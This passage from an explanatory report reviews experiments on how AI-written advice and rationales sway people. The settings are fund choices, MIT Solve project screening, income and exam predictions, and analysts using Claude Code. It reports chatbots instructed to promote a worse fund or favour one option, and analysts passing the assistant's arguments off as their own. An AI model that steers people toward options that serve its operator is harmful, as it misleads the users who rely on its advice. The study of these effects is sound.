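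Labels may have less influence than the text beside them. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum. They kept the facts, main reasoning and recommendation the same, and separately varied whether the source label was correct, wrong or missing. Style affected people's judgements of the advice more broadly than labels did. People preferred the planner's style even without a label, and a bank can easily have a chatbot write in that style. The participants only stated what they would do, so this is weaker evidence than the fund choices.

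The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but this disclosure doesn't tell them whose interests the AI serves. MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, goes further by requiring firms to act in the client's best interests, even when software gives the advice. It also bars firms from rewarding staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to instructing an AI to favour a product.

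They also propose that firms screen out any product that is never better than an available alternative and sometimes worse, unless they can document why it suits the client. A program could have done this here with the formula above. The screen would catch fewer problems among real products, which often differ in several ways, but it doesn't depend on customers noticing the problems. Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for the screen, because people rated the neutral chatbot 3.75 on a five-point scale even when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

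### Screening health projects

An AI's reasons can also influence people when nobody has told it to sell anything. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 real submissions should advance. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

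The submissions came from a 2024 competition on health equity. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were non-expert community volunteers, so press descriptions of 228 "experienced evaluators" overstate the group's expertise.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, reports that evaluators who never saw the AI's recommendations made decisions that matched them 54% of the time. Agreement was about 75% when evaluators saw a recommendation, with or without a rationale. Most of the increase therefore came from the recommendation itself.

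Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that evaluators who read a rationale were especially likely to follow the AI's advice to reject a project. If overall agreement with the AI was nearly the same with and without a rationale, then either these evaluators followed its advice to pass projects slightly less often, or the extra agreement on rejections was small.

The researchers compared evaluators' decisions with those of a panel of four human experts. Evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with the panel more than those without AI. Adding the rationale did not increase agreement further, and it led evaluators to reject more projects that the panel would have advanced. According to Wright, the paper attributes this to evaluators relying on persuasive text instead of checking for themselves, which made them less likely to overrule the AI when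 they should have.

The experiment's 2025 conference abstract reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but in the account Wright quotes, only the recommendation without reasons improved decisions. In both accounts, the rationale added nothing, but neither proves that it made decisions worse overall. The improvement can be statistically significant in one group and not in the other even when the difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

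The panel's verdict is also an opinion, because nobody could yet observe whether the projects would succeed. But the pattern of extra rejections is believable, because almost every early project has a real weakness, such as an untested budget. Citing that weakness may be accurate without justifying rejection, just as correctly noting a mole's uneven shape doesn't show that the mole is dangerous.

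Wrong rejections are particularly harmful at this stage because a good project that fails the first round may not be reviewed again. Later judges can still turn down a weak project that passes, though reviewing it takes some of their time.

### Neutral, persuasive and propagandistic reasons

If reasons increase compliance because they are persuasive, more persuasive writing should increase it further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks unrelated to investment or funding. Half of the 320 participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, based on census data such as education and occupation. The other half judged whether a secondary school student would pass a course. Each participant made 20 judgements with a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o and learned after each one whether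 they had been right.

Some participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write normally, persuasively, or in a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". One propagandistic explanation described a young executive as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

None of the explanations measurably changed accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it appeared alone, and the increase with the persuasive explanation was nearly significant. The propagandistic explanation seemed to have less effect, perhaps because people found it ridiculous. It also made them slower to answer.

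In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra compliance was with wrong predictions. This would explain why accuracy didn't rise even though GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. Fewer people outperformed the AI after reading persuasive or propagandistic explanations (37 of 160) than after reading neutral ones or none (49 of 160), but that difference could be due to chance.

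The neutral explanations still favored GPT-4o's prediction, because the model had to give the prediction first and then explain it. For example, the young executive worked only 28 hours a week, which counts against a high income. In the neutral version, GPT-4o mentioned the short hours but discounted them because executives often receive bonuses and share options. It also discounted them in the other two versions.

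### An instruction to sell, or reasons of any kind

People may follow an AI's rationale because someone instructed the AI to sell them something, or because reasons of any kind make advice easier to accept. The fund experiment shows how much harm an instruction to sell can do. The MIT Solve experiment and the one by Marusich and colleagues suggest that reasons can increase compliance even without such an instruction, at least for some recommendations.

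An instruction to sell probably does most of its harm by determining which option the AI argues for. The chatbot in the fund experiment was given no persuasive techniques, yet it still moved a large share of investors to the worse fund. Marusich and colleagues did ask for a persuasive style, but it increased compliance no more than plain reasons did. Experiments on confident wording had mixed results (see "Medical students choosing a drug with explained and unexplained advice"). Rules that only stopped chatbots from sounding pushy would therefore probably leave most of the harm in place.

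Experts can also follow an AI instructed to favour one side. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 experienced data analysts used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to recommend whether a fictional advice programme for farms should expand or stop. For each of four choices of method, the researchers told the assistant to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random, without distorting the data.

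The analysts chose the option the assistant favoured 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected if it had no influence. Those who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the assistant argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% used the assistant's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Since both options were reasonable, following the assistant wasn't necessarily a mistake. But an analyst who repeats the assistant's argument as her own can easily mislead the people who decide on the funding.

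Disclosing interests can't help when nobody stands to gain from the AI's recommendations, as in the MIT Solve experiment. Telling evaluators that nobody stood to gain would have been truthful, but it might have made them even less careful. Okoone reports that the researchers suggest testing a display with reasons both for and against each project, which would at least avoid giving evaluators a complete argument for only one side.

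Explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI's advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that people planning nurses' shifts liked explanations but accepted no more of the AI's suggestions with them than without them. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. An explanation can therefore draw attention away from the evidence even when it doesn't change the decision.

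### When following the AI more often helps

If the AI is better than the person, greater compliance may seem like a good thing, whatever causes it. There is a sound argument for this in a choice between two options. Whenever the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

AI's accuracy − person's accuracy = share of cases where only the AI is right − share where only the person is right

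If the AI is more accurate than the person, it must be right in more than half of their disagreements. A person who defers to the AI in a random selection of those disagreements will therefore do better on average.

But people don't choose at random when to defer to the AI. For example, an evaluator working alone might be right in 65 of 100 decisions, while the AI is right in 80.

| | Decisions |
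|---|---|
| Both right | 55 |
| Only the AI right | 25 |
| Only the evaluator right | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

She and the AI disagree in 35 cases. When she sees only its recommendation, she follows it in the 20 where she feels least sure, and the AI is right in 18 of those. She is then right in 81 cases: the 55 where both were right, the 18 where she rightly followed the AI, and 8 where she rightly kept her own answer. Adding a persuasive rationale makes her follow the AI in the other 15 disagreements as well. The AI is right in only 7 of these, so she is right in 80 cases instead of 81. Following the AI more often makes her less accurate, even though the AI is far more accurate than she is on her own.

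The invented numbers match the pattern the MIT Solve researchers describe, in which the AI's recommendation helps but adding a rationale makes people less likely to overrule it when they should. In many other experiments, including those with radiologists, car buyers and members of the public judging moles, people with AI advice still did worse than the AI alone, and following the advice more often would usually have made them more accurate.

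Someone who relies on this argument needs to know that the AI is more accurate on the cases at hand, and that the mistakes people would add by following it are no worse than those they would avoid. The AI must also be set up to serve the person it advises. In the fund experiment, GPT-5 mini was far better than people at finding the better fund, but this didn't help investors when it was instructed to promote the worse one.

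Chatbots without such instructions may well give many people better financial guidance than they would manage alone. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a simulation in which virtual people followed advice from ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash from age 22 to 90, using prompts written by 1,000 real people. They saved more during working life and held fewer shares after 45 than people actually do, which is closer to standard economic models. The advice was worse at adjusting spending after a shock to income. Someone who has never saved would probably benefit from following it more closely, but a person who has just lost her job has more reason to be careful.

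### Customers of a savings bank

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks, whereas the investors in the fund experiment were online participants with pennies at stake. The researchers approached customers at a branch and gave them money to invest in personal loans. Customers made a decision, received advice and then decided again, and their earnings depended on their choices.

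The researchers randomly assigned each customer to advice from an AI, advice from a banker who had seen the AI's recommendation and had the final say, or the banker's advice without any mention of AI. The bankers often changed the AI's advice, but its average quality stayed about the same.

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, particularly for riskier loans, and they ended up better off as a result. This is good evidence from real customers that following advice more closely can benefit people when the advice is sound. Whether customers knew that the banker had used AI made no significant difference.

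This result differs from that of the fund experiment, where the chatbot persuaded more people than human advisers did, but the two experiments were also set up differently. The fund chatbot argued in a conversation and the human advisers were strangers online, whereas the savings bank's customers were in their own branch. The bank experiment also varied who gave the advice, not whether it came with reasons, so it can't show what a written rationale would have added.

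A follow-up online experiment suggested that people followed the banker's advice because her involvement made them feel more comfortable. It found no sign that they expected the advice to be more accurate. The advice happened to be good, but the same comfort could just as easily lead people to buy the worse of two funds if a banker recommended it.
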